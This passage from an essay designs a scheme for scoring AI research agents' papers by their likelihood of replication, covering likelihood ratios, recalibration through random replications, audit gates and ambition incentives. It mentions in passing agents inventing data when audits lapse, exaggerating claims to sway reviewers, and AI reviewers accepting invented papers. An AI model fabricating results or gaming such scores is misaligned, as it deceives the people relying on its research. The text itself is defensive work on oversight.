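The second check helps less if it misses the same problems as the first, which is a reason to have people do it. Barnett and colleagues suggest using automated systems to flag laboratories and having people audit the flagged ones, which would probably be cheaper than relying on people alone.

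### From verified features to a probability

After the gates, the scorer can use the remaining features to estimate how likely a claim is to replicate. Suppose half of all accepted claims replicate, so the odds are 1 to 1. If the main result survives most other reasonable analyses of the data, a feature with a likelihood ratio of 2, the odds become 2 to 1. If the main test also used data that the platform locked until registration, with a ratio of 1.5, they become 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%. (Both ratios are invented.)

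Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the features are independent both among claims that replicate and among claims that don't. Careful agents may often produce claims with both features, and then the second feature adds less evidence than it would alone. If claims with both features replicate 69% of the time, the scorer should use that figure instead of the one from multiplying. With enough data, a statistical model can directly estimate the probability of replication for each combination of features.

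The ratios have to come from agents' papers, and even those from last year's agents may be out of date.

### Recalibrating with replications

A platform can estimate the ratios by trying to replicate a random sample of agents' claims at regular intervals. Suppose it tests 200 claims, of which 100 replicate and 100 do not. It then counts how many claims in each group had a certain verified feature.

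| Sample | Feature present, replicated | Feature present, not replicated | Likelihood ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 1.50 | 1.26 to 1.78 |
| Second year | 90 of 100 | 88 of 100 | 1.02 | 0.93 to 1.13 |

The feature was informative in the first year, but by the second year nearly all the failed claims had it too, so the scorer should stop giving credit for it. With only 40 replications and the same percentages as in the first year, the interval would have run from 1.02 to 2.21, barely enough to show that the feature was informative.

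The sample has to be random. If the platform replicates only prominent or suspicious claims, the ratios may not apply to other claims. The platform can give prominent or suspicious claims a higher chance of selection if it knows every claim's chance and weights each sampled claim by 1 divided by that chance.

If a fifth of successful replications were recorded as failures and a fifth of failures as successes, the ratio of 1.50 would be measured as 1.27. It may therefore be worth collecting another year of data before the scorer drops a feature whose measured ratio is slightly above 1.

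A platform may still need a check after dropping the feature from the score. If every paper has genuine data because agents fear an audit, genuine data no longer distinguish one paper from another, and the ratio is 1. But if the platform stopped auditing, invented data would probably return. The platform should keep such a check as a gate and test it from time to time by planting counterfeits and counting how many the check detects. If the check no longer detects them, the platform has to repair or replace it.

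The main obstacle is cost. Two hundred replications at $40,000 each, the price in the cancer biology project, would cost $8 million. New runs of a small simulation cost almost nothing, so a platform can recalibrate often in computational fields and less often elsewhere. The third round of the prediction competition suggests that the platform can't assume the ratios carry over between fields.

Replications are probably more useful for correcting the score than for punishing agents when single papers fail to replicate. Barnett and colleagues report that in an earlier simulation of human laboratories, research quality declined even with such punishment, because too many other careless laboratories were still rewarded. Punishment would also hurt honest agents that tested a risky idea and had bad luck.

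### Whether the checks favour unambitious research

Critics could object that this scheme rewards tidy studies of small questions. An agent that compares two labels can easily register a complete plan, share 600 rows of data and pass every gate. But an agent trying to discover a new material may change course many times, use several instruments and get results that are hard to repeat.

Part of this objection is that larger projects have more chances to fail a gate. If each component has a 2% chance of an innocent fault that fails a gate, a study with one component fails 2% of the time, and a project with 20 components fails 33% of the time. A platform can reduce this disadvantage by applying the gates only to the components that support the main claim, and by letting the agent repair faults before submission. A secondary result that fails can then be removed from the paper without causing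 the whole project to fail.

Rewarding only the probability of replication would be a larger mistake. Suppose an agent can choose between a safe claim with an 80% chance of replicating and an ambitious one with a 20% chance. If the score is the probability, the agent will choose the safe claim. Suppose instead that the score is the probability multiplied by importance, and that the safe claim has an importance of 1 and the ambitious one 10. The safe claim then scores 0.8 and the ambitious one scores 2.

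Someone then has to judge importance, and agents will try to influence that judgment as well. AI reviewers accepted invented papers most readily when the papers claimed very large improvements. The platform can have reviewers rate the importance of the question in the registered plan, before there are any results to exaggerate. This takes reviewers' time, and they may still prefer familiar questions. Barnett and colleagues cite a review that found suggestive evidence that peer reviewers of funding applications are biased against innovation.

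Rewarding the number of papers would also discourage careful work. In the simulation by Barnett and colleagues, audits prevented the decline in quality in every run when laboratories responded with a small increase in effort, but in only 9% of runs when the increase was ten times as large. The most careful laboratories published fewer papers and lost out to their competitors. Adding up an agent's scores over all its papers would create the same pressure. A platform could instead judge each developer on a fixed number of papers that the developer nominates before knowing the results.

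These changes don't help exploratory research much, because it often has no plan to check and no spare data for a second test. A platform could score exploratory papers separately, by how often their ideas lead to claims that later pass a preregistered test. That score would take longer to produce, so an agent with a short training schedule might never receive it.
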